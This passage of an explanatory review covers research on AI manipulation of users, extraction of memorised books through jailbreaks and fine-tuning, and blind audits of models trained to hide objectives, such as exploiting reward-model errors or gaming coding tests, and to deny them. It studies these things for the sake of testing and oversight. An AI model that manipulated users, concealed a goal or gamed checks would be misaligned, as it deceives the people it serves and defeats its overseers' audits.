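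In the health experiments, however, explicit steering flipped 55% of opposing beliefs and non-explicit steering flipped 41%, so instructions to manipulate did seem to help. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure cues in these conversations because they had validated the judge only on policy. Their evidence shows that the number of cues can be a poor predictor of belief change, but it does not show that manipulative techniques never work.

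A change of mind is not evidence of manipulation either, since someone may move from 40 to 75 because the model gave her a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". To show that manipulation caused the change, they would need a comparison group who talked to a model that had the same goal but used only fair arguments. The non-explicit condition comes closest, but the model still hid its goal and used some manipulative cues.

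### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate experiment that tested whether existing detectors could identify conversations that changed people's beliefs. In it, 1,035 people in the US and the UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. The paper calls the dataset of these conversations and the theory behind it PUPPET.

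In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive. Some incentives were harmful, such as encouraging people to spend more than they needed to or to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Others were meant to benefit the user, such as pointing out cheaper options. In half the conditions, the model received personal details from a questionnaire. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

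Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to score every conversation with prompts from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or assessing persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of how persuasive the model had been correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and that correlation was just 0.137. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04.

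Shen and colleagues argue that recognising manipulative language is a different task from predicting its effect, and they do not conclude that the detectors are useless. Crude manipulation can fail to change anyone's view, while subtle steering can work without any language a detector would recognise. PUPPET also includes conversations in which a benign model persuaded people to spend less. A good manipulation detector should not flag those conversations, however much the person's view changed.

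The researchers next asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the initial rating. The predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. This is much better than the detectors' results, but the comparison favours the predictors because they were given the initial rating. That rating is informative by itself, since someone who begins at 95 has little room to move up.

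The predictions were also of limited practical use. The best model's typical error was about 20 points, compared with roughly 22 points (the standard deviation of the real changes) from guessing the average change for everyone. Adding demographic details and personality scores made little difference for most of the models. According to the paper's abstract, models underestimate how far people's beliefs move, but the detailed results are mixed. The average change was 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and Meta's Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1.

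### Simulated users

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so in many benchmarks a language model plays the user. CogManip, a benchmark by Yue and colleagues, has 1,000 scenarios covering emotional support, shopping, life decisions, civic issues and unclear rules. The researchers gave each of 13 models a hidden target and a description of the user's vulnerabilities, then had it talk for four rounds with a user played by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

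Yue and colleagues used this method to compare 13 models on the same scenarios without exposing anyone to manipulation. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) had average scores above 30, significantly higher than the other nine. GPT-5.4 was not among the four, although it is about as capable. The most common strategies included flattery and pretending to be neutral. None of the models flatly denied something the user had said about their own experience.

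The judge also rated how well the simulated user resisted. Resistance ratings were much lower in conversations rated more manipulative, with a correlation of −0.89 across averages for each model and type of scenario. Much of this correlation may come from how Yue and colleagues built the test. The simulated user's instructions gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the model targeted one of its weaknesses, and the same judge produced both ratings from the same conversation.

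Simulated and real users may respond differently to emotional pressure. Among CogManip's simulated users, "emotional blackmail", which includes amplifying someone's fears, was more strongly associated with reduced resistance than any other strategy. Among real people in the Google DeepMind experiments, appeals to fear were associated with less belief change. The studies used different models and definitions, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to rank strategies by how well they work on simulated users.

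Simulated users may also affect how often a model tries to manipulate. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of replies containing a cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They attribute the rise mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. But they could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would read the replies, which may explain some of the rise.

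CogManip's scores also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The judge is told to count even one extra sentence of empathy if the model planned it as a tactic, and not to give a score of zero lightly. Yue and colleagues checked the judge against 14 human annotators on 1,680 conversations and found a correlation of 0.459 after adjusting for how harshly each annotator marked, which they consider strong evidence that the judge is reliable. A correlation of this size shows that the judge and the annotators were responding to some of the same things, but they could still disagree considerably about any one conversation. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack the irrationality and resistance of real ones, and that the judge may miss subtle tactics.

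### Why one score does not describe a model

A judge that reads only a conversation cannot always detect what is false or missing. If a chatbot says that a laptop has excellent reviews, the conversation may not show that the battery is faulty. CogManip's judge could also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan. Zaman and colleagues created situations in which a program already had the relevant facts, so they did not need such a judge.

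Zaman and colleagues ran 13,590 test scenarios with six models. In the sales test, the model received a product's true specifications and known defects, and a scripted buyer asked five questions. A program compared the answers with the record and calculated the share that were false or misleading. In a bargaining test, each model knew how much it valued some tokens, and the program counted a lie if the model overstated that value by more than 10%. Other tests involved arguing for a false claim before a panel of simulated jurors, contributing to a shared fund, rating candidates on a committee, and sorting a user's email.

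They then ranked the models for each test by how much each model manipulated when the system prompt permitted it. The rankings from the first five tests were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055 across the ten pairs of tests. The correlation between the debate and sales tests was −0.54. When allowed to manipulate, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly everything for itself in the shared-fund test, but only 19% of its answers as a seller were false or misleading.

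With only six models, any one of these correlations could easily be due to chance. The tests also interpret manipulation broadly, since a model can keep its tokens out of a shared fund without influencing anyone's reasoning. The rankings may disagree partly because the tests measure different kinds of selfish behaviour. Even so, a model's good result in the debate test gave no good reason to expect it to be honest with customers in a sales job.

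The conditions that encouraged manipulation also varied between tests. When models made claims about existing facts or the merits of candidates, manipulation depended mainly on how much they needed to mislead to succeed. For example, a seller with a defective product misled buyers more often than one with a good product. In the shared-fund test, what the system prompt permitted mattered most, and in bargaining it was the penalty for lying. Zaman and colleagues correctly predicted that the system prompt would also matter most in the email test, where the model was under pressure to hide certain messages from the user. Six tests are too few to establish a general rule, but these results suggest that a tester should vary the prompt, the rewards and the difficulty before concluding that a model does not manipulate.

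### Paid participants and prompted models

The experiments with real people were all artificial. Participants recruited online discussed invented products for small sums, knowing they were in a study. They may have changed their minds easily because they had little reason to care about a fictitious fund and no way to look up the products. But an hour with an unfamiliar chatbot may influence people much less than months with one they trust.

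Akbulut and colleagues accept that an online study is far from real life, but point out that participants believed they were risking real money. Shen and colleagues kept the stakes low to protect people and think their results may understate manipulation in medical, financial or political settings. They also relied only on participants' own ratings of their beliefs and could not follow participants over time. Researchers can fill part of this gap by checking records of real conversations for signs of lost autonomy that develop over weeks.

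Another objection is that the researchers told the models what to do. Gemini had a covert goal even under non-explicit steering, CogManip gave models a hidden target, and Zaman and colleagues based their rankings on prompts that allowed manipulation. These results don't measure how often an ordinary chatbot manipulates people without such instructions.

Google DeepMind (2026) says in a blog post that it deliberately simulated misuse. Akbulut and colleagues add that their two kinds of steering represent different threats. Someone might write a prompt designed to manipulate people, or a business might give a model an innocent-looking goal and let it choose the methods. The second threat is realistic because businesses use chatbots to sell things.

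Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary use with simulated participants. The judge found manipulative cues in 1.9% of the model's replies when the model was told only to help the simulated person reach a decision, and in 22.3% when it had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. An auditor who tests a model without a business's system prompt could therefore miss most of the manipulation that the business's customers encounter.

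## How can outsiders tell what training data a closed model will give up?

Leaked training data is easier to recognise than manipulation, which people can disagree about. A tester can compare a model's output with the original document and count the matching words. A result with no matches is much harder to interpret, because the model may never have stored the document, or may have stored it but output a refusal.

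### Memorisation

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar and common facts, but it gives the exact wording of some passages such high probabilities that it can reproduce them. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, call a piece of training data memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model.

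Small differences in these probabilities greatly change how often a model reproduces a passage. If a model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole passage in about 60% of attempts (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). With a probability of 0.9 per token, it will succeed only about once in 200 attempts. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the weights hold statistical relationships rather than a file, so a memorised passage may appear in one reply and not in the next.

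Cooper and Grimmelmann also distinguish extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to produce a near-exact copy of training text, from regurgitation, in which the model produces one regardless of the user's intent. The model memorises text during training, but whether that text reaches a user depends on the design of the whole system, including any filters the developer adds.

### Extraction, membership inference and canaries

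Extraction is the most direct test. With an open-weight model that has not yet been trained to converse, researchers usually take 100 tokens of its training data, supply the first 50, and check whether the model produces exactly the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) write in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* that researchers tend to treat 50 tokens as the shortest output that is valid evidence. Counting near-exact copies as well reveals significantly more extraction.

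An outsider testing a closed chatbot usually doesn't know what was in its training data, so they have to compare its output with text the developer probably used and look for matches too long to be a coincidence. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues did this with ChatGPT, using a large collection of text that resembled its likely training data. The longest exact match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record was in the training set, without extracting it. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, but they also give high probabilities to any ordinary sentence. The strongest methods correct for this by training many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checking which group the target model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large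 Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of these methods to models with up to a billion weights. It worked better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that the test scores a random training record higher than a random one from outside the training set, so guessing would give 0.5.

A score in this range is poor evidence about any one person's data. Suppose a test flags 40% of records that were in the training set and 15% of those that were not. If a hospital checks 10,000 records, 100 of which were in the training set, the test correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 1,485, so only 2.6% of the flagged records were used in training. An outsider would also struggle to run the strongest version of this kind of test on a large closed model, because it requires the target's token probabilities and many comparable models.

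A canary is a unique string that someone plants in the training data, such as an invented sentence ending in six random digits. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) traces the method to 2019. There are a million possible endings, so a model that completes the sentence with the planted digits has almost certainly memorised them. The tester can also plant some canaries once and others a hundred times to measure how repetition affects memorisation. But the tester needs the cooperation of whoever controls the training data. Outsiders can publish a canary on their own website, but they won't know whether the developer collected the page or deleted it while cleaning the data.

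| Test | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Black-box, plus a copy of the suspected text | The model memorised this text, so the text was in its training data | The model may have memorised it but refused, or a filter may have blocked it |
| Membership inference | Usually token probabilities; many reference models for the strongest methods | The record was more likely than before to have been in the training set | The record may have been there without leaving a detectable trace |
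| Canaries | Control over some training data before training, then at least black-box access | The model memorised the planted string | Real records may differ from the canary in wording or number of copies |

### Extracting books from four production models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the US, from four commercial models and compared the output with the originals. They published the results in January 2026 in *Extracting books from production language models*.

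Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book that the model reproduced in long, almost exact passages. A program calculates it in four steps:

1. It finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, then discards any result with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words.
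4. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that are left and divides by the length of the book.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, GPT-4.1 produced about 3,200 matching words. The book has roughly 80,000, so the recall is:

3,200 ÷ 80,000 = 4.0%

This measure is cautious because it excludes passages that the model reproduced in the wrong order and text that only imitates the book. GPT-4.1 wrote pages that followed the plot of *A Game of Thrones* with the same characters, but its recall for that book was zero. The researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the four models' training data ended, and extracted none of it.

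The table shows their results for *Harry Potter*. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's refusals. The cost is for the main extraction run.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Jailbreak used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No | $8.16 |
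| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes | $1.37 |

The experiment doesn't show that Claude had memorised the book and GPT-4.1 mostly had not. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% mainly reflects where the refusal came. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more text from it. They had also chosen different settings for each model, and their main results show the single run that extracted the most. With Gemini, changing only the settings could greatly change how much text was extracted. Ahmed and colleagues therefore decline to rank the models by how much they memorise.

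The four figures are better evidence about each model separately. Even GPT-4.1's longest block, at 821 words, is far too long to match the novel by chance, so all four models must have memorised at least part of *Harry Potter*.

### Why a failed extraction proves so little

A successful extraction proves memorisation, but an attempt may fail only because a refusal or filter blocked it that time. Testing a version from an earlier stage of training can reveal memorised text that the later version doesn't reproduce. Meta published two versions of its Llama 3.1 405B model, one from before and one from after it was trained to follow instructions. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier version reproduced as much as 92% of a book, by a looser measure than near-verbatim recall. For the later version, the figures were between 10.5% and 24.5%. An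 auditor with access only to the later version might have concluded that the model had memorised little.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the later version, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples came from novels by Haruki Murakami, but the model again reproduced between 49.7% and 80.3% of the test books, so the text of those books had evidently remained in the weights.

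The main experiments applied the same idea to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, using 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune some models through an API without revealing the weights. This goes beyond black-box access because the customer changes the model, but an auditor can do it without an agreement with the developer. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no matching run longer than 26 words from any of the books. After fine-tuning on Murakami's work alone, the models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, even though the researchers supplied no passages from those authors' books. The longest run exceeded 460 words.

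The looser measure, book memorisation coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five words matching the model's output in any of 100 attempts per excerpt, excluding phrases that were in the researchers' own request. GPT-4o averaged about 7% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on the books tested.

That average mostly reflects short matches. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the coverage, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%, or roughly 3% of a typical book. Liu and colleagues found far fewer such matches between unrelated books, so chance can't explain the increase. But for many books the evidence is mostly scattered phrases. It is much stronger for *Coraline*, where GPT-4o's runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the text.

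One experiment supports the view that fine-tuning on familiar material restores access to what a model has already memorised, rather than simply teaching it to write like a novelist. Liu and colleagues tested extraction of *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning models on two alternatives to Murakami's novels. Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the original training data, had about the same effect as Murakami's. Machine-written stories, which probably were not in that data, produced almost no long matches. The comparison used only one test book.

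Extraction cannot always establish where the developer got the text. Liu and colleagues found no exact match in two large collections of web pages for about 61% of the extracted runs they checked, and 80 of the 81 books appear in known collections of pirated books. The researchers consider this strong circumstantial evidence that some developers trained on complete pirated copies. However, many of the missing runs turned up when they ignored capitalization and punctuation, so some of the text may have come from ordinary websites.

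### Famous books and private records

*Harry Potter* is unusual because copies, excerpts and quotations of it are all over the internet, while a patient's letter to a clinic might appear in the training data once or not at all. Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads tended to have higher coverage (a correlation of 0.70). Ahmed and colleagues could not get any of the four models to start reproducing the romance novel *The Duchess War*.

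*How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation of 200 books across a range of models and found that it varied enormously by book and model. One of the researchers told 404 Media, a technology news site, that the models had memorised essentially nothing of many books. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has memorised of one book, and results for bestsellers are an even poorer guide to whether it has memorised one patient's letter. The book studies' finding that refusals can hide memorised text does carry over.

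Rare text can leak too. Researchers use the term "k-eidetic memorisation" for text that someone can extract from a model even though it appears in at most *k* training examples. The most worrying case is *k* = 1. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses 1,000 passages that each appear only once in a public training set. In this respect, they resemble private records more closely than bestsellers do.

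Repetition may matter less for personal details in fine-tuning data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of times a detail appeared in this data was a poor predictor of how often a small Llama model reproduced it. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records therefore shouldn't assume that a customer who appears only once is safe. Extraction rates also differed between seven languages, and larger models reproduced more personal data overall. These results may not apply to a model's original training, which uses much more text and where earlier work found that repetition did matter.

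A match is weaker evidence of memorization for personal data than for books, because a phone number or email address is too short to rule out other explanations. Models readily invent addresses that look real, and someone who knows a person's name and employer can often guess their work address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) therefore proposes tests that control for such cues in the request. A chatbot with web search may also find a number online rather than reproduce it from training data, and an agent may pass on data it was handling for someone else, which is a separate kind of leak.

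Researchers can check whether a model's output appears in its training data if they have that data. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), 5,000 requests that named nobody led the open-weight model GPT-J-6B to produce an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in its training data. The addresses came from the Enron emails, a collection of messages from a collapsed energy company. The researchers could distinguish real addresses from invented ones only because they could look them up. The result is still not clean evidence about records that appear only once in the training data, because one employee's address can appear in hundreds of messages. With a closed model, an outsider could check whether an address exists but usually not whether it was in the training data.

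### What developers say and do

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. Both statements are true if a copy means a readable file, but they are hard to reconcile with the extraction results if it means anything from which someone can recover the text.

Developers also object that extraction is not normal use. According to Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry*, OpenAI's lawyers responded to a New York Times lawsuit by arguing that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way". Sag (2026) similarly argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in such cases, and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains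 a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward.

Ease of extraction is a reasonable test of whether a model will replace sales of a novel, since anyone can pirate the book for less than Ahmed and colleagues spent extracting it. Difficult extraction is less reassuring for private data, because one determined person who recovers a home address may be enough to cause harm. Extraction also doesn't always require a jailbreak, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of *Harry Potter* without one.

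Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, which *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* describes as a substantial help. The other common measures, which act after memorisation, are training models to refuse, adding instructions to the system prompt, and filtering requests and replies. When Liu and colleagues tested Gemini, Google's filter sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice naming the book it had recognised, which lowered some of Gemini's scores.

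A filter that blocks exact copies can still let through the same information in slightly different words. It also needs text to compare the output with. Google can recognise a famous novel, but to recognise every private letter in the training data, a developer would have to know which letters were there and keep a searchable copy of them.

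## Can auditors find a tendency the model has been trained to hide?

A tester who suspects that a model memorised a novel can compare its output with the book, and one who suspects sycophancy can ask the same question twice. But auditors often have to start without knowing what problem to look for. A model may misbehave only with certain users or on certain subjects, and may have been trained to deny it when asked.

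Red-teaming can uncover some of these tendencies, but a red team that finds nothing can't tell whether the model is harmless or the search was poor. Researchers have therefore started to test auditing methods on models they have deliberately given faults.

### How a blind audit works

One team trains a model to have a particular fault and keeps the fault secret. A second team investigates the model and reports what it believes is wrong. The first team knows which fault it planted, so it can score the report. Researchers can repeat the audit with different tools to see which ones help.

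If the model revealed its fault when asked, even a poor auditor would find it. The team that plants the fault therefore usually also trains the model not to reveal it under questioning.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind audit by four teams. The fault planted in the model was a kind of sycophancy towards the training process rather than towards users. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a separate AI model that has learned to score replies by imitating human judgements. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting them.

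The training team did three things to Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. It invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It then trained Claude on machine-written documents that presented these errors as real.
2. It trained Claude to exploit 47 of the 52 errors.
3. It trained Claude never to admit why it behaved this way.

Claude went on to exploit errors it had only read about. Nothing else connected the 52 behaviours, so Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

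The auditing teams knew none of this. They began with an open-ended investigation. Anthropic then told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list any others with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to say that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and produce the full list.

The auditors began by chatting with the model and noting anything odd. For example, it put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, gave the vague answer that chocolate added depth of flavour. It rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10 when asked. Some auditors also used prefilling, writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. When they began a reply as if it were private notes on what to leave out, the model sometimes added that it should not mention reward models.

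The three teams with a representative sample of the training data all succeeded. The key step was finding the small set of documents about reward models' errors. The teams could then read about the errors in the documents or ask the model to list all the information it had about them. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as features that people can often interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and found one that also responded strongly to the documents.

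### What the losing team lacked

The fourth team, which had only API access, failed. It could send the model messages but could not see its weights or training data. Because the team lacked both, its failure doesn't show whether auditors need the weights in particular.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the training data mattered more than the sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's researchers put the same sentence about concerning behaviours into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. The search found the documents about reward models just as well as the sparse autoencoder had. An auditor with the training data but not the weights could probably have made the same breakthrough.

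The sparse autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular reply. For example, an auditor might want to know why the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text only finds other recipes. But the researchers found that some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were related to errors in reward models. They switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

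With only four teams, the losing team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, and notes that real training data may not contain a few documents that fully explain what is wrong with a model. For example, OpenAI suspected that a combination of reward signals made its April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic. An auditor could not have found such a cause by searching for a document that explained the problem.

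### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Human auditors are scarce, and once they know the answer they can't take the same test again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They also trained many more models, combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting each one and two ways of training the model not to confess:

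14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models

Several of the behaviours are forms of sycophancy or possible manipulation, such as flattering users, agreeing with them when they are wrong, and steering conversations towards emotional attachment. Others are political, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. None of the 14 involves leaking sensitive data, so the results provide little evidence about whether auditors could find a leak.

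All the models in the main results were versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers trained half of them on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then confessed readily. To train them not to confess, an automated red-teaming program searched for prompts that produced confessions, and another language model rewrote the replies to remove the admissions. The milder form of training taught the models to give the rewritten replies, and the stronger form also made the original confessions less likely. Before this training, the document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones to about 9%. The stronger form reduced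 these rates to about 2% and 1%, as Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write system prompts and hold conversations with the model. In 12 of the 13 set-ups, it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an LLM judge counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for 896 runs per set-up.

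Three of the tools get text from a model in unusual ways. One uses prefilling. Another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because anti-confession training may have affected only what it writes as the assistant. The third, text completion, removes the chat format and has the model continue plain text. Each tool came in a basic version, where the agent had to think of inputs itself, and an assisted version, where another language model wrote a varied batch of inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

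| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Basic versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The blog post gives a slightly higher figure, about 37%, for ordinary chat. By either figure, conversation alone uncovered the behaviour in more than a third of runs. Conversation worked reliably for flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which appeared in the models' ordinary replies.

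The averages hide a large difference between the models. Assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder anti-confession training, and 82.6% on those with the stronger kind. Since all four groups of models had the same number of runs, its average success rate on the conversation-trained models must have been:

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) ÷ 2 = 31.4%

Text completion has an advantage on document-trained models because it has them produce the kind of text they learned from. The conversation-trained models with the stronger anti-confession training were the hardest group to audit. The agent succeeded on them in an average of 22.2% of runs across the set-ups. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat on this group, and the best tool beat chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

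The white-box tools had mixed results. On document-trained models with the milder anti-confession training, the five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same training. On models with the stronger anti-confession training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone.

These success rates limit how reassuring a clean audit can be. Suppose one model in five has a hidden fault and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of faults, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 10%. If it finds only 22%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 16%. Real audits do raise false alarms, but AuditBench does not measure how often, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

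### Cases where one tool made the difference

One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic sees nothing unusual. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent used the assisted tool that has the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both models had the milder anti-confession training.

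A sparse autoencoder helped with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when someone raised specific legislation. Using ordinary chat, the auditing agent discovered this scepticism in one run out of 16. The sparse autoencoder showed the agent features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 15 runs with assisted prefilling and 15 with assisted text completion. The researchers had refined their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the tools may do less well on an unfamiliar model.

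Some models were sycophantic and agreed with users who were wrong. The agent identified this behaviour in only 17 of 64 runs when it used ordinary chat, but in 41 when it had results from Petri. Petri had turned 106 short instructions into longer conversations with each model and saved the 50 that it scored as most worrying or strange. Agreement with mistaken users may be easier to see over several exchanges than in a single reply.

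The agent had no instruction to look for sycophancy. An open-ended audit is useful for finding faults that nobody has thought of, but it can miss a fault that a simple targeted test would probably catch.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using the agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's success rate.

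In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often began the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. This explains much of the advantage of the assisted tools, which ran many different inputs without relying on the agent to think of them.

Other tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Most of Petri's standard instructions concern opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with the planted behaviours. As a result, the agent found a behaviour based on concern for animals in 37 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it. Steering models towards honesty caused a different problem, as they often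 reported faults they didn't have.

The agent also sometimes saw the right evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected answers only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this pattern directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

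Some of these failures probably occurred because the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model with limited ability. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less assistance. Their results still show that a developer shouldn't judge an auditing tool only by whether its output contains the answer, since someone has to recognise the answer among the rest of the output.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

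An auditor who has two versions of a model can look for what changed between them instead of searching everything the newer one might do. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces two ways to do this and tests both on AuditBench.

The white-box method, rank truncation, starts by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then splits each table of differences into simple components and orders them by size:

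new weights − old weights = largest component + next largest + …

The method keeps only the largest component, on the theory that it contains most of the planted behaviour. It worked much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but only about as well as the baseline on models trained on conversations.

The other method, adversarial decoding, compares the scores that two models give each possible next token and exaggerates the differences. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Both versions give "Thanks" a score of 9. The old version gives "Anthropic" a score of 2 and the new one gives it 5, so neither is likely to write it. If a program adds three times the change to the new score, "Anthropic" gets:

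5 + 3 × (5 − 2) = 14

The score for "Thanks" stays at 9, so the program now chooses "Anthropic", which gives the auditor a clue. This method performed as well as rank truncation. It also worked when the researchers used a model with a safety prompt for comparison instead of the old version. They call it a black-box method, but it needs token scores, which strict black-box access doesn't provide.

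AuditBench may be an unusually easy test for rank truncation. It planted the behaviours by adding adapters, small sets of extra weights that limit the difference between the old and new versions of any table of weights to at most 128 components. An unrestricted change to one of the larger tables could have thousands. A developer's regular update might change many things at once, and the largest component might have nothing to do with the fault.

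Even so, comparing versions suits the problem OpenAI faced in April 2025, when it had both the old GPT-4o and the sycophantic update but didn't know which differences mattered. Outsiders rarely have access to both versions of a closed model.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. An auditor with the weights can calculate which inputs are likely to trigger bad behaviour, examine the activations or train the model further, while an auditor without them has to think of the right messages to send. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum that auditors should have. Black-box tests are the closest to ordinary use, since steering a model's activations produces behaviour that no user would encounter.

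The three best tools in AuditBench were black-box, which seems to count against Casper and colleagues, but the comparison partly measures how well the researchers had developed each tool. They gave those three tools an assistant that wrote varied inputs, and without it the tools were no better than ordinary chat. The white-box tools had no such assistant, though the researchers did filter some of the tools' output.

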